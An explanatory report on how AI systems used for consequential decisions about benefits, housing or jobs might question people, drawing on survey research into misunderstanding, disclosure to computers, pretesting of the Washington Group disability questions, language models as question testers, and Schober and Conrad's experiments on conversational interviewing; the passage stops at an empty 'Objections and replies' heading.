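# How AI systems should question people before making consequential decisions about them

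## How people answer questions, and what changes when a decision depends on it

Public agencies, landlords, hospitals and employers use AI systems to help decide who gets a benefit, a home, a treatment or a job. These systems rely largely on what people say about themselves, so their decisions depend on how well the answers match what the questions were meant to find out. Suppose a woman applies for a housing allowance, and the online form asks for the number of people in her household. Her brother has been sleeping on her sofa since he lost his flat, so she types "2", which is true in the ordinary sense of the words. Under the agency's rules, a guest who stays less than three months does not count, but the form doesn't include this rule. The software adds her brother's wages to hers, the total exceeds the limit, and the agency refuses the claim.

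The woman is the affected person, meaning the person a decision is about, whether or not she is the one using the AI. The refusal is a consequential decision, one that changes a person's access to housing, income, legal status, health care, work or liberty. The agency lacked context, meaning facts about her circumstances that the decision-maker does not yet have and that could change the decision. She could have supplied it in one sentence (he is a guest and leaves next month), and would gladly have done so had she known it mattered.

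At any point in a case like this, an AI can decide on the information it has, ask a question, or defer the decision so that it can ask more later or pass the case to a human. If it wrongly refuses, the woman may lose her flat. A question takes up her time, and a badly worded one can introduce a new error. Deferral leaves her without the money while she waits. The AI can calculate whether a question is worth asking, but only with an estimate of how likely her present answer is to be wrong. The answer "2" looks ordinary, so making that estimate takes some knowledge of how answers go wrong.

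### Four steps, with room for error at each

Survey researchers have studied how people answer questions longer than anyone else, because surveys depend on accurate answers. In the 1980s, Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues wrote *Background Papers* for a project that brought survey researchers together with cognitive scientists. It described what is now called the response process, in which a person understands the question, recalls the relevant facts, forms a judgment if the question calls for one, and fits the result to an answer.

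Their example is the health survey question "Have you seen a doctor in the past two weeks?" One person takes "the past two weeks" to mean this calendar week and the one before it, while another counts back fourteen days. At least one of them has made a comprehension error, which means understanding the question differently from how its author meant it, usually without noticing. Someone who understands the period correctly may still remember two similar visits as one, which is an error of recall. A third person remembers the visit well but cannot date it and has to judge whether it falls inside the period. People tend to place emotionally charged events closer to the present than they were, so they may wrongly count a frightening appointment from last month. At the last step, a person who remembers the facts correctly may leave out an embarrassing visit, invent one to avoid disappointing the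 interviewer, or decide whether a telephone call to the doctor counts by guessing how complete an answer the interviewer wants.

People don't always follow these steps in order. Some choose an answer before the interviewer has finished the question, and some refuse to answer so they don't have to search their memory. The scheme is still useful because errors at different steps need different remedies. Repeating a question might help someone remember, but a person who misunderstood it will probably misunderstand it the same way again.

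Comprehension deserves the most suspicion. People fill the gaps in what they read or hear with inferences from background knowledge, and, as Tourangeau and colleagues point out, they do not sharply separate inferences that must be true from those that are merely likely. Neighbouring questions also affect how people interpret a question. In some surveys, people answered a question about their general happiness differently when they had just been asked about their marriage, and one explanation is that they took the general question to cover everything except their marriage. Similarly, an applicant who has just described a bad back on a disability form could leave it out when answering the next question, about overall health. Questionnaire designers rarely find such problems by rereading a question, so they test drafts on people who think aloud as they answer.

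### Shortcuts, agreement and suggestion

The four steps describe someone who is trying to answer well. Tourangeau looked back at the model decades later in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint* (2018) and found it still productive, but thought it neglected motivation and the social side of being questioned. The best-known supplement on motivation is the idea of satisficing, which Krosnick applied to surveys in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991). When a good answer would take real effort, some people give one that is merely acceptable. They search their memory only partially or not at all. For example, a tenant is satisficing if a form asks for every address from the past five years and they write down the two that come to mind at once.

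Acquiescence is the tendency to say yes or agree regardless of content. For example, a man might say yes when a nurse asks whether he can manage the stairs alone, then say yes ten minutes later when she asks whether he needs help on the stairs. People often agree because it takes the least effort, but they also do so out of politeness or deference to authority.

Suggestibility is more damaging because a person takes what a question implied into their own account or memory. For example, a tenant describes an argument with her landlord, and an official asks, "What did your landlord say when he threatened you?" In the next interview, she calls it a threat herself, and by then she may remember it as one.

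A liar knows what the question means, knows the true answer and gives a different one in order to mislead. In the doctor example, only some of the errors at the last step fit that description. The woman with the brother on her sofa misunderstood the question, but a clerk who later found out about the three-month rule and her "2" might think she had lied if the mistake had raised her allowance. A misunderstanding and a lie can look the same on the record, even though a misunderstanding calls for an explanation of the question and a lie perhaps for a penalty. An AI that treats every wrong answer as a lie will therefore punish people for misunderstandings caused by its own wording.

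### What stakes add

A survey respondent who answers carelessly loses nothing. Once a decision depends on the answer, people have reasons to tailor what they say, and those reasons do not all favor the same answer.

People may hide symptoms when they fear the consequences of disclosing them. US soldiers returning from deployment fill in a symptom checklist that goes into their military health records, and many worry that they will lose a posting or a security clearance if they admit to symptoms. *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier comparison in which soldiers who filled in the checklist anonymously reported two to four times as many mental health symptoms as the official results showed. The anonymous group had volunteered, so self-selection may explain some of the gap, but the gap is still large for a checklist meant to find people who need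 care.

The same symptoms can instead lead people to exaggerate. Someone applying for a disability benefit who has good days and bad days has good reason to describe a bad one. They may be trying to inflate the claim, or they may be making a fair guess about which day to describe, since many forms don't specify.

People also guess at what the decision-maker wants to hear. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, which found that people who believe an AI is assessing them present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expect a human assessor. In one study, some participants described how they approach tasks, with no mention of assessment, and rated themselves 5.42 on average on a seven-point scale of analytical thinking. The average was 5.60 for participants who expected a human assessor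 and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. These differences are modest, but a selection threshold can magnify their effect. With an illustrative cut-off of 6, 27% of participants would have got the job only under AI assessment. Most of the studies used online panels and imagined applications, though a ranking task with a real place in a research pool at stake gave the same result.

The guess seems to come from a folk theory that AI values logic. When the researchers had participants write down why that expectation might be wrong, the difference from human assessment disappeared. Telling participants that a human would make the final decision only reduced the difference. An agency could correct bad guesses by telling people what it looks for, but that would also tell them how to tailor their answers. Job applicants already act on their own theories of what AI looks for. In *Expecting Too Much,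 Getting Too Little* (2026), a study of automated job interviews, 41 Reddit users and nine interviewees described using particular keywords on purpose.

Distrust of the asker is harder to detect in an answer. A person who suspects that the agency is looking for reasons to refuse them will answer briefly and volunteer nothing, and their answer will read much like one from somebody who has nothing to add.

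### Whether people tell computers more

Fairly good evidence supports the long-standing hope that people will admit to a machine what they would hide from a person, but it has limits that matter when a decision depends on their answers.

*It's Only a Computer*, by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, is one of the cleaner tests of whether people respond to who they believe is listening or to who actually is. Participants talked about their health with a virtual human, an animated figure on a screen that holds a spoken interview. The researchers told some participants that a computer ran the figure and others that a person in the next room controlled it. Regardless of what participants were told, the figure was sometimes automated and sometimes controlled by a person. Those who believed a computer ran it reported less fear of disclosing things and less effort to make a good impression. Who really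 ran the figure made no difference to either. These are reports about feelings, though, and the analysis kept only 154 of the 239 recruits. Those excluded included people who had missed or disbelieved what they were told.

*Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones* (Schober, Conrad and colleagues, 2015) compared 634 iPhone users who were randomly assigned to answer the same 32 questions by voice or text message, asked by either a professional interviewer or a scripted automated system. People admitted to more undesirable behaviour with the automated system than with the human and, separately, more in text than in speech. The effect of text was sizeable on some questions. For example, 25.4% of those who texted said they exercised less than once a week, against 12.9% of those who spoke. Some of people's apparent candour towards a machine may therefore be relief at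 not having to say something aloud. The automated interviews also lost more people partway, about 14% of those who started, against 3% for human voice interviews and 7% for human text interviews. The researchers calculate that these dropouts cannot plausibly account for the extra disclosure, but when a benefit is at stake, losing an applicant halfway is itself a serious failure.

People who disclose more are not necessarily answering more accurately, and Schober and colleagues had no records to check against. *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, by Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau, compared recent graduates' answers about flattering and unflattering parts of their time at university with the university's own records. Graduates who answered on the web revealed more, and answered more accurately, than those who spoke to a telephone interviewer. Those who used an automated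 telephone system fell in between.

The test closest to a real decision involved soldiers. Lucas and colleagues compared what the same National Guard members reported on an official checklist, on an anonymous version of it and to a virtual interviewer. Out of three core symptoms of post-traumatic stress, they reported an average of 0.25 on the official checklist, 0.33 on the anonymous one and 0.79 to the virtual interviewer. The increase with the interviewer is large, but the study had only 24 people, and the small gap between the two checklists does not fit the earlier finding about anonymity. A second study, with 126 soldiers and veterans and matched wording, found a smaller difference, 1.21 against 1.05, which fell just short of statistical significance. The difference was clear only among people with milder symptoms. The virtual interviewer also used open prompts, which let people answer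 in their own words, while the checklists offered yes or no, and it always came after the anonymous checklist. Either of these could explain some of the difference.

Studies of chatbots and AI voice interviewers show less difference between talking to an AI and talking to a human. When asked directly in *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025), 14 participants found it easier to disclose things to a chatbot, six preferred a human and 44 saw no great difference. Some of the six worried that their personal information would become part of the chatbot's data. Most respondents in *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) felt at least as comfortable talking to an AI as to a human about money, crime and violence. *Audio, video, chat, email, or survey* found no significant difference in self-reported disclosure across several kinds of online interview. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), five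 of 15 people felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody seemed to be watching, but some participants gave shallower answers because there was no human listener they felt obliged to engage with.

People can also say too much. *Disclose with Care* (2026), an experiment with 188 people, confirmed that interviewees overshare personal details with chatbots. It also found that letting them revise the transcript with an AI's help reduced oversharing without making the data worse. Oversharing in a survey is a privacy problem, but a stray detail in an application for asylum or housing can lead to a rejection.

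A larger problem is that none of these disclosure studies used people's answers to make decisions about them. People's candour with a computer is usually explained by the absence of anyone to judge them. That explanation no longer holds when the AI, or the agency behind it, is judging them, and the findings on how people behave under AI assessment suggest that they will again try to control the impression they make.

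### Forms and dialogues

A form gives every applicant the same words in the same order, so an auditor can compare two cases and a person who has lost a claim can check exactly what the agency asked. But people can understand the same words differently. Tourangeau and colleagues cite research in which even a common phrase such as "energy crisis" had a wide range of meanings, and different kinds of people favoured different ones. They suggest, as a rough guideline, that questions tailored to different groups may work better than uniform ones, because people differ in the background knowledge they use to interpret a question.

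In a dialogue, the interviewer, human or AI, can adapt to the person by explaining what "household" covers or following up an odd answer. But two people in the same position may then hear different questions, and only one may get a chance to explain. Each extra sentence may also suggest an answer. A warmer manner has mixed effects too. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) reviews research in which more conversational chatbots drew out more disclosure, but also slightly more of the answers people think they ought to give.

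A printed line under the box, telling her to leave out short-term guests, would have worked as well as any conversation for the woman with her brother on the sofa, and it would have cost less. But it would not have helped an applicant whose lodger is also her unpaid carer if nobody had thought of that case when writing the form.

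## Testing questions before use: the Washington Group disability questions

The agency with the housing form could have learned about guests on sofas before it refused anybody if it had given the draft form to a couple of dozen people and asked each of them how they arrived at their number. Survey researchers call this cognitive interviewing, and they use it to check whether people understand a question the way its author meant it. Police use a different technique, also called the "cognitive interview", to help witnesses remember what they saw.

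The Washington Group's six short questions about disability are a large-scale example of testing questions before use. Census offices and survey agencies in many countries use them, and the statisticians who wrote them published the problems with the drafts.

### From draft to retest

Researchers start by recruiting people like those who will eventually answer the questions, and it helps to include those most likely to struggle. For example, *The Serendiptionnaire* (2026) describes testing a questionnaire about serendipity with people deliberately recruited across different levels of English and education.

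Each person answers the draft question as they would on the real form, and many interviewers ask them to think aloud as they do. A 2026 guide in QRCA Views, a magazine for qualitative researchers, suggests the instruction "tell me everything you are thinking about as you decide on your answer". Many people fall silent or just repeat the question, so interviewers also use probes, which are follow-up questions about how someone understood the question or reached the answer. They write some probes in advance and ask everyone the same ones ("Who did you count as part of your household?"). They make up others on the spot when someone pauses or changes an answer. For example, the interviewers for *The Serendiptionnaire* asked after long pauses whether the question had been difficult.

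The researchers then compare the interviews and look for patterns in what people took the words to mean. A Washington Group presentation on the method gives the example of a question about difficulty walking short distances, such as 100 yards. Some people know how far 100 yards is, while others work it out, estimate or guess. All of them can tick "no difficulty", and a reader of the completed form couldn't tell who had done which.

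The researchers then reword the question and test it again. Retesting matters because the new wording can cause other problems. According to the University of Michigan's guidelines for cross-cultural surveys, a change that solves a problem in one country may make the answers harder to compare with those from another.

### Six questions instead of one

Asking people "Do you have a disability?" misses many disabled people, because the answers depend heavily on who accepts the label. Some take the word to mean something severe and permanent, like blindness or paralysis. A man of 78 who can no longer climb stairs may put it down to his age. Others understand the word but find it shameful, or don't want to apply it to their child.

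The Washington Group on Disability Statistics, which national statistical offices formed under the United Nations in 2001, left the word "disability" out of its short set of questions. The questions ask about difficulty with six basic activities: seeing, hearing, walking or climbing steps, remembering or concentrating, washing or dressing, and communicating. People choose between no difficulty, some difficulty, a lot of difficulty and "cannot do at all". In its reports, such as one from 2025 on the United States, the group counts someone as disabled if they choose either of the last two answers for at least one activity.

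The Washington Group's *Summary of results of pre-tests of the WG short set of questions* (2006) describes how the draft questions performed in countries including Brazil, Egypt, Kenya and Vietnam. Between 852 and 1,197 people answered each draft question and then more detailed questions about the same activity. For vision, these included whether they could read a newspaper and recognise someone seven metres away. The analysts looked for people whose answers to the draft and detailed questions were inconsistent, and used further questions to find out why.

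| Activity | Answers that did not fit | What the tests suggested | What the group did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | 191 of 1,014 (19%) | Some people missed or misread "even if wearing glasses" | Advised translators to convey the idea, not the literal words |
| Hearing | 37 of 877 (4%) | Some people thought a slight difficulty not worth reporting | Kept the question |
| Walking or climbing steps | 81 of 852 (10%) | The detailed questions covered other things, such as sitting and standing | Kept the question and decided against adding a distance |
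| Remembering or concentrating | 82 of 920 (9%) | People may report some difficulty because they are busy or stressed | Kept the question |
| Washing or dressing | 96 of 1,197 (8%) | In Vietnam, people were unsure whether it meant being able to wash or actually doing it | Kept the question |
| Communicating | 85 of 1,165 (7%) | A long opening phrase distracted people, and some reported trouble with a second language | Reworded the question |

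An inconsistent answer is only a sign of possible misunderstanding. For vision, the number of inconsistent answers fell from 191 to 117 once the analysts accounted for people who said that seeing took effort or was often difficult. These people had a real difficulty, perhaps a cataract or one bad eye, that the newspaper and seven-metre questions had missed. Answer patterns in seven countries suggested that people had overlooked the words about glasses, but respondents in four of those countries understood them. If the group had relied on statistics alone, it would have tried to fix wording that was already clear to people in those four countries.

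The communication question changed most. The draft began "Because of a physical, mental or emotional health condition", then asked "do you have difficulty communicating", and gave understanding others and being understood by them as examples. It was so long that interviewers had to repeat it. Of the 85 people whose answers were inconsistent, 58 said yes to this question and no to every detailed one. Some had focused on the opening phrase. Others had trouble communicating only because the country's main language was not their own.

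The group recommended moving the health phrase to an introduction before all six questions. This could have led to counting even more people whose only difficulty was with a second language, whom nobody had meant to include, so the group also recommended referring to the person's normal language. The final version, which Carpenter and colleagues (2024) reprint, excludes these people by beginning with "Using your usual language" before asking about difficulty communicating.

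The four answer options also help separate milder difficulties from more serious ones. They were already in the drafts, but the tests showed how to use them. An overworked parent who forgets appointments will probably choose "some difficulty" with remembering, and a yes/no question would put that parent in the same category as someone with dementia. The group's analysts therefore suggested drawing the line between "some" and "a lot". The questions leave out time periods such as "in the past six months" because, as the Washington Group (2020) explains, testing showed that a period confuses people and that their answers often do not relate to it anyway.

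When the group discussed adding a distance to the walking question, it concluded that more detail would make the question less comprehensive and more complicated, and that some error was acceptable. Accepting some error is reasonable for a census, because mistaken yes and no answers partly cancel out. That reasoning doesn't apply to a decision about one person, because a man who wrongly loses a mobility benefit isn't helped when someone else wrongly receives one. An AI that used these questions to assess claims would have wording that most people understand, but it would also be accepting a level of error that the group chose for statistics.

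People can also understand a question perfectly and still have no chance to report what matters. The University of Kansas reports in *Federal surveys missing as many as 43 percent of individuals with disabilities* that the short set and the other set common in US federal surveys miss up to 43% of the people they should count, especially those with psychiatric disabilities or chronic illness. That figure depends on the broader definition of disability in the university's own survey. But *Disability Measures Used in U.S. Federal Surveys Significantly Underreport Disability Status* (Vaitsiakhovich, Landes and colleagues, 2025) found in national health data that both sets undercount disabilities their questions do not directly address. In 2006 the Washington Group had already noted that the question about remembering and concentrating might miss children with learning problems and people with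 intellectual disabilities, though people understood the question well. Cognitive interviews check whether people understand a question as its author intended, so they are poor at showing that the question was meant to cover too little.

### How far to trust the results

In *Survey Pretesting: Do Different Methods Produce Different Results?* (1994), Presser and Blair compared four ways of testing questions: ordinary trial runs, systematic coding of how interviewers and respondents behaved, cognitive interviews, and panels of experts. They applied each method repeatedly to the same questionnaire. The panels found the most problems on average. Only trial runs and behaviour coding exposed much of the trouble interviewers had with the questionnaire, while cognitive interviews mainly found problems with meaning. Behaviour coding gave the most consistent results from one trial to the next. A designer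 who uses only one method will therefore miss some kinds of problem.

A longer list of problems is not necessarily better, since some may not be real. *Survey question evaluation at scale* (Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2007 comparison in which a checklist called the Question Appraisal System found more problems than either cognitive interviews or informal expert review. The researchers who ran the comparison warned that the checklist may encourage false alarms.

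In 1997, Willis and Schechter tested whether problems found in cognitive interviews also affect answers in real surveys. They took five questions that had done badly in the interviews, wrote a new version of each, predicted how the answers would change, and gave the old and new versions to different groups in field surveys. Four of the five predictions were correct. One question asked how much time people spent on strenuous activity in a typical day, and in the interviews people seemed to feel that they ought to report some. When the new version first asked whether they did any at all, more people said they did none. Five questions are a small sample, but later work is consistent with this result. In comparisons by Maitland and Presser that Roberts and colleagues review, cognitive interviews and expert review predicted problems in the field better than checklists did.

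The least reliable part of cognitive interviewing is interpreting what people say. In *Sources of Error in Cognitive Interviews*, Conrad and Blair (2009) told some interviewers to probe only about things the person had said and let others probe whenever they saw fit. Independent judges who listened to all the interviews agreed surprisingly little about whether a given remark revealed a problem. The restricted interviewers found fewer possible problems, but the judges agreed more about them. When interviewers in either group probed beyond what the person had said, they tended to perceive problems that most judges did not. Some of those probes may have suggested a confusion that the person did not have before. The judges did agree fairly well on which questions most needed repair, so the method is better at identifying bad questions than at explaining any one person's difficulty with them.

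One remedy is to script more of the probes in advance. *Cognitive Interviews* (2007), a guide to best practice, suggests that ordinary survey interviewers reading scripted probes may produce better data than social scientists who make up their own.

The number of interviews matters more than many researchers have assumed. For *The Effect of Sample Size on Cognitive Interview Findings* (2006), researchers conducted 90 interviews and repeatedly drew samples of 5 to 50 from them to see what a smaller study would have found. The small samples typical in practice missed many problems, including serious ones, and even samples of 50 missed some.

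Blair and Conrad (2011), in *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting*, explain why with a simple model. Suppose that a share *p* of people have a certain problem with a question, and that an interview with one of them reveals it with probability *d*. The chance of seeing the problem at least once in *n* interviews is then

1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ

If a misreading affects one person in 20 and every interview with an affected person reveals it, 10 interviews have a 40% chance of catching it and 50 have a 92% chance. If only half of the interviews with affected people reveal it, the chances fall to 22% and 72%. Conrad and Blair's judges give little reason to assume that detection is nearly perfect.

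### Language models as testers

Because interviews are slow and expensive, researchers have tried using language models for parts of the testing. The simplest part is reading a draft and listing its problems. Roberts and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, check 118 draft questions written by graduate students. It used the Question Appraisal System, a checklist of 27 yes/no decisions per question, such as whether the wording is vague or an answer option is missing. GPT-4 flagged an average of 3.5 problems per question, compared with 6.3 for the students, who were checking their own work, and 12.1 for an expert. GPT-4 took less than a minute per question, and the expert took about 15 minutes.

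The expert may have been too strict, and the researchers do not treat her verdicts as the truth. On a subset of 30 questions, three experts agreed on 72% of decisions, only slightly more than the 69% agreement between models and experts. An earlier study by Metheney and Yehle, which Roberts and colleagues also review, found the opposite imbalance. In that study, in about 15% of cases the models flagged problems that a human expert had not, and in about 5% they missed problems the expert had flagged.

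GPT-4 was particularly poor at noticing when people might feel pressure to give a respectable answer. On the 30 questions, it caught 21% of the problems that the strict expert had flagged as likely to bias answers, such as sensitive wording or demands on memory. Anthropic's newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 62%, more than the novices' 42% and close to the other experts' 67%, although it also raised more flags that the expert did not share. GPT-4's results are therefore weak evidence of what current models can do.

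A more ambitious idea is to have the model go through a cognitive interview itself. Sturgis, Roberts and Robinson (2026), in *LLMs for survey pretesting*, planted known flaws in 20 questions and added seven questions from the European Social Survey for comparison. Their best set of instructions for simulated cognitive testing detected 75% of the flaws with few false alarms. Asking a model for an expert review found different kinds of flaw, much as Presser and Blair had found with humans. Testing a 20-item questionnaire took less than an hour and cost a few dollars. But the results depended heavily on the instructions and the model, and some models that caught more flaws were also much worse at telling flawed questions from good ones. The researchers also already knew about the flaws they planted, whereas the housing agency didn't know its question was flawed.

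To discover an unexpected misreading, a simulated respondent must misunderstand the question as real people do, and the evidence on this is discouraging. Lenzner and Hadler (2025), in *Integrating ChatGPT into the cognitive pretesting of questionnaires*, re-examined 10 questions they had already tested on people. In their first results, ChatGPT often agreed with human experts about likely problems, useful probes and how to classify people's replies, but the replies it generated only marginally matched those of real respondents.

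Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, ran a stricter test of a different skill, predicting people's answers. They built 1,271 simulated residents of the Baltimore area, each from a real person's answers to an earlier survey, and registered the simulated answers to 22 new questions before 1,161 real residents answered them. The simulation ranked the questions fairly well by their average answer, with a correlation of 0.71 (a perfect ranking would score 1). That can help a designer spot a question to which nearly everyone will give the same answer. The researchers did not test whether simulation can find problems of understanding, but one of their side results suggests that it would struggle. The simulation predicted that 4% of residents would know nothing about Homeland, a local neighbourhood, but the real figure was 56%. Simulated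 applicants may well also understand what a housing agency means by "household" when real applicants do not.

Simulated people also differ too little from one another, and their differences don't match those between real people. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 31 models on one survey question, with each model simulating the same 30 people 20 times. The correlation between a simulated person's average answer and the real person's answer was 0.05 on average, and 0.26 for the best model. One model came very close to the human average by choosing the same option in 552 of 560 tries. Checking only averages would miss the loss of the unusual answers that a pretest is meant to bring out.

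For now, it is sensible to use models to criticise early drafts, propose probes and sort the replies, but to test the questions on real people, including people who read poorly or have complicated lives.

### The unusual case

A good pretest removes the misreadings that many people share. It would very likely have caught the problem with the guest on the sofa, because plenty of households have one. It is much less likely to catch the problem with the lodger who is also an unpaid carer. If one applicant in 1,000 is in that position, then by Blair and Conrad's formula a pretest would need about 2,300 interviews to have a 90% chance of including at least one of them, assuming that the interview always reveals the problem. An agency that handles 200,000 applications a year would receive about 200 from people in that position.

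Finding the case would also not settle how to word the form. The agency could add lines about lodgers who provide care, students home for the summer, and husbands in prison, but every applicant would have to read all of them. The added complexity would cause errors among people who had understood the short version, as the Washington Group feared would happen with its walking question.

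## Fixed wording compared with explanation: the Schober and Conrad experiments

The housing agency could explain its rules only to applicants who need the explanation, instead of adding a line to the form for every unusual household. A clerk or an AI would ask how many people live in the home and bring up the three-month limit if the applicant mentioned a guest. Survey researchers have long disagreed about whether interviewers should explain questions in this way. The psychologists Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad tested the practice in a series of experiments from the 1990s onwards.

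### The dispute

Schober and Conrad's standard example comes from a US government survey that asks people whether they had "more than one job" last week, counting part-time, evening and weekend work. A woman who babysits for three families understands the words but can't tell whether to say yes. They call this a complicated mapping, meaning that it is unclear how a person's circumstances fit the words of a question. The mapping would have been straightforward if she had babysat for one family all week. Under the survey's official definition, she has one job, because someone who does the same type of work for several employers has one job if that is common in the occupation. The definition lists babysitters as an example.

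Suppose she asks the interviewer whether three families means three jobs. In standardized interviewing, every person hears the same words and the interviewer does not explain them. *Standardized Survey Interviewing*, a 1990 book by Floyd Fowler and Thomas Mangione, sets out the strict version, which allows the interviewer to repeat the question or tell her that it means whatever it means to her. An interviewer who explains may push people towards an answer, and different interviewers may push in different directions, so the results partly depend on who asked. Even a correct explanation breaks the rule, because some people hear it and others don't.

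Suchman and Jordan (1990), in *Interactional troubles in face-to-face survey interviews*, objected that the survey interview relies on ordinary conversation while suppressing crucial parts of it. Normally, people ask what the other person means and correct each other until they agree well enough to go on. Suchman and Jordan wanted interviewers to keep a question's meaning constant, even if that took different words for different people. Schober and Conrad turned this idea into conversational interviewing, in which the interviewer reads the question as written and then says whatever the person needs to understand it as intended. Conrad and Schober, in *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality*, also doubt that the strict interviewer's replies are neutral. Repeating the question to the babysitter suggests that her reading of it is right, though it often isn't.

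### Invented cases with known answers

In a real survey, nobody has a list of the correct answers, so it is hard to say which technique is more accurate. In a laboratory study published in 1997, Schober and Conrad solved this problem by using invented scenarios. Paid volunteers answered questions by telephone, using floor plans, purchase receipts and short descriptions of someone's work as if these described real people. The 12 questions came from three government surveys with published definitions, and the agencies had pretested all of them. Half of each volunteer's scenarios were straightforward and half were complicated. For a question about half bathrooms, for example, one floor plan showed a small room with a toilet and a sink. Another showed a room with only one fixture, which doesn't count because the official definition requires two.

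The 22 interviewers worked for the US Census Bureau and never saw the scenarios. They all spent about an hour learning the definitions. Half then practised strict standardized interviewing, in which they could not give respondents the definitions, and half practised conversational interviewing.

Conrad and Schober, in *How Interviewers’ Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data*, report that interviewing technique made no difference when the match between a question's terms and a person's circumstances was straightforward. People answered correctly 97% of the time in standardized interviews and 98% in conversational ones. When the match was complicated, accuracy was 28% in standardized interviews and 87% in conversational ones.

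A score of 28% is worse than people would get by tossing a coin on a yes/no question, but the respondents were probably not guessing. The researchers built the complicated scenarios around things that the definitions specifically include or exclude, so an ordinary reading of the words would have led many people to the same wrong answer. These questions had already passed pretesting, which should worry anyone who relies on pretesting alone.

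### Who starts the explanation

In full conversational interviewing, interviewers can offer help that nobody requested and put it in their own words. Some survey organisations allow less, for example by letting interviewers read out an official definition to people who ask for one. Schober, Conrad and Fricker, in *When and How Should Survey Interviewers Clarify Question Meaning?*, tested three of these intermediate techniques with 66 more volunteers and the same questions and scenarios.

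When interviewers could help only on request, the researchers defined a request strictly. An interviewer could help someone who asked whether babysitting for two families counted as one job or two, but not someone who only said "Well, I babysit for two families".

| Who could start an explanation | How the interviewer worded it | Median length | Accuracy on complicated mappings |
|---|---|---|---|
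| Nobody (strictly standardized) | No explanation | 3.41 minutes | 28% |
| The respondent | Official text | 7.83 minutes | In between |
| The respondent | Own words | 7.43 minutes | In between |
| Either of them | Official text | 7.62 minutes | In between |
| Either of them (conversational) | Own words | 11.47 minutes | 87% |

The three intermediate techniques did not differ reliably in accuracy or length. Compared with having interviewers read scripted help only on request, it made little difference to let them volunteer the script or use their own words when asked. Accuracy rose further when they could both volunteer help and use their own words.

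Across the five techniques, each extra minute went with a gain of about seven percentage points in accuracy on complicated mappings. The correlation is 0.98, but three of the five points nearly coincide, so the figure is only a rough estimate of how much time greater accuracy takes. It doesn't mean that any extra minute of talk will help. Schober, Conrad and Fricker (2004), in *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews*, found 46 complicated cases in which the interviewer had read out only parts of the definition that did not apply. People then answered correctly 33% of the time, hardly better than the 27% they managed with no help. One volunteer who asked what "part-time" meant heard a long passage about regular arrangements and pay in kind, with nothing about babysitters, and then asked, "Now what was your question again?"

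Conversational interviewers also spent a lot of time on people who didn't need it. Even when it was clear how a question applied, they and the volunteers used more than four times as many words as in standardized interviews.

The same paper describes 11 other Census Bureau interviewers questioning 21 people in their usual way. They kept to strict standardized practice for about 80% of the questions, and accuracy on complicated mappings was 36%. On the complicated questions where they departed from it, usually by asking a follow-up question of their own, accuracy was 79%. The most experienced interviewers got the least accurate answers to complicated questions, perhaps because they tended to stick more closely to the script. The sample is tiny, but it shows that the problem was not limited to interviewers newly trained in an extreme version of the method.

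### Real households

In the laboratory studies, half of all cases were designed so that it was hard to tell how the question applied to the respondent's situation. If such cases are rare in ordinary life, an interviewer who explains everything mostly wastes time. Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, therefore made the comparison with 227 people from a national sample, who answered about their own homes and purchases.

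Each person answered the same 10 questions twice, about a week apart, with a different interviewer each time. The first interview was always standardized. The second was standardized again for 118 people, chosen at random, and conversational for the other 109. People who had misunderstood a question would probably misunderstand it the same way in another standardized interview, whereas a conversational interviewer might correct the misunderstanding. The researchers therefore expected more answers to change in the conversational group. In that group 21.8% of answers changed, compared with 11.0% in the standardized group. The 11.0% presumably reflects ordinary lapses of memory and reporting.

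Because a changed answer isn't necessarily a better one, the researchers also asked everyone who reported a purchase to say what they had bought, and compared the lists with the official definitions. In the first interview, 57% of the listed purchases fitted the definitions. In the second, 57% still did for people who had another standardized interview, but 95% did for those who had a conversational one. Many people had counted the cost of renting a truck as a moving expense, for instance, although the survey's definition covered only professional movers. This check misses anyone who wrongly said no in both interviews, because they never listed any purchases.

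One of the housing questions nearly matched the one on the housing agency's form. In the first interview, a respondent said that five people lived in the home, hesitated, and mentioned a sister at college who lived there in the summer. The interviewer, who could not explain the question, asked how many the respondent would say lived there. The respondent said five again, and the interviewer recorded it. A week later, a different interviewer asked the same question and got the same answer. This interviewer then explained that the survey did not count guests or people who were living away on business, in the armed forces or at school, and the respondent said, "Okay then four".

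The respondent got no help after raising the right doubt in the first interview, but in the second the interviewer explained the rule without the respondent raising any doubt. Most of the corrections in the study came about in this second way. Conrad and Schober transcribed a subsample that included 165 questions from conversational interviews. Respondents explicitly asked for clarification on only six of them (4%), while interviewers gave explanations on 143. Thirty-five answers changed from the week before, all after the interviewer had intervened. Even if all six requests had led to changed answers, an interviewer who waited to be asked would have missed at least 29 of the 35.

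People asked for help far more often in the laboratory, on 47% of the complicated questions in the groups where it was available. The telephone interviewers may have prevented some requests by giving part of the definition before the person had said anything, which they did on 44% of the questions. But Conrad and Schober also suggest that people keep quiet because it can be embarrassing to ask what an everyday word means, and because it takes effort to put the doubt into words. Many people don't ask because they are completely confident in their misunderstanding of the question.

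A computer version of the experiment removed most of the embarrassment and effort, because people could click on a highlighted word to see its definition. They looked up definitions for 23% of the questions when the researchers told them only that definitions were available, and for 81% when the researchers added that they would sometimes need the definitions to answer correctly. After this warning, they checked about as often for straightforward cases as for complicated ones, so it made them check more but didn't help them notice which questions they had misread. Still, a form with its definitions behind a small question mark will do much less good than one that starts with a warning that ordinary words have special meanings in it.

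Interviewers can also notice when people are having trouble but don't ask for help. Conrad's *Conversational Interviewing* summarises a 2012 experiment in which people who hesitated or looked away while answering gave less reliable answers. These signs were more common and more informative in conversational interviews, perhaps because people show their uncertainty more when doing so might get them help. The signs are missing when someone only types a number into a box.

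### Objections and replies

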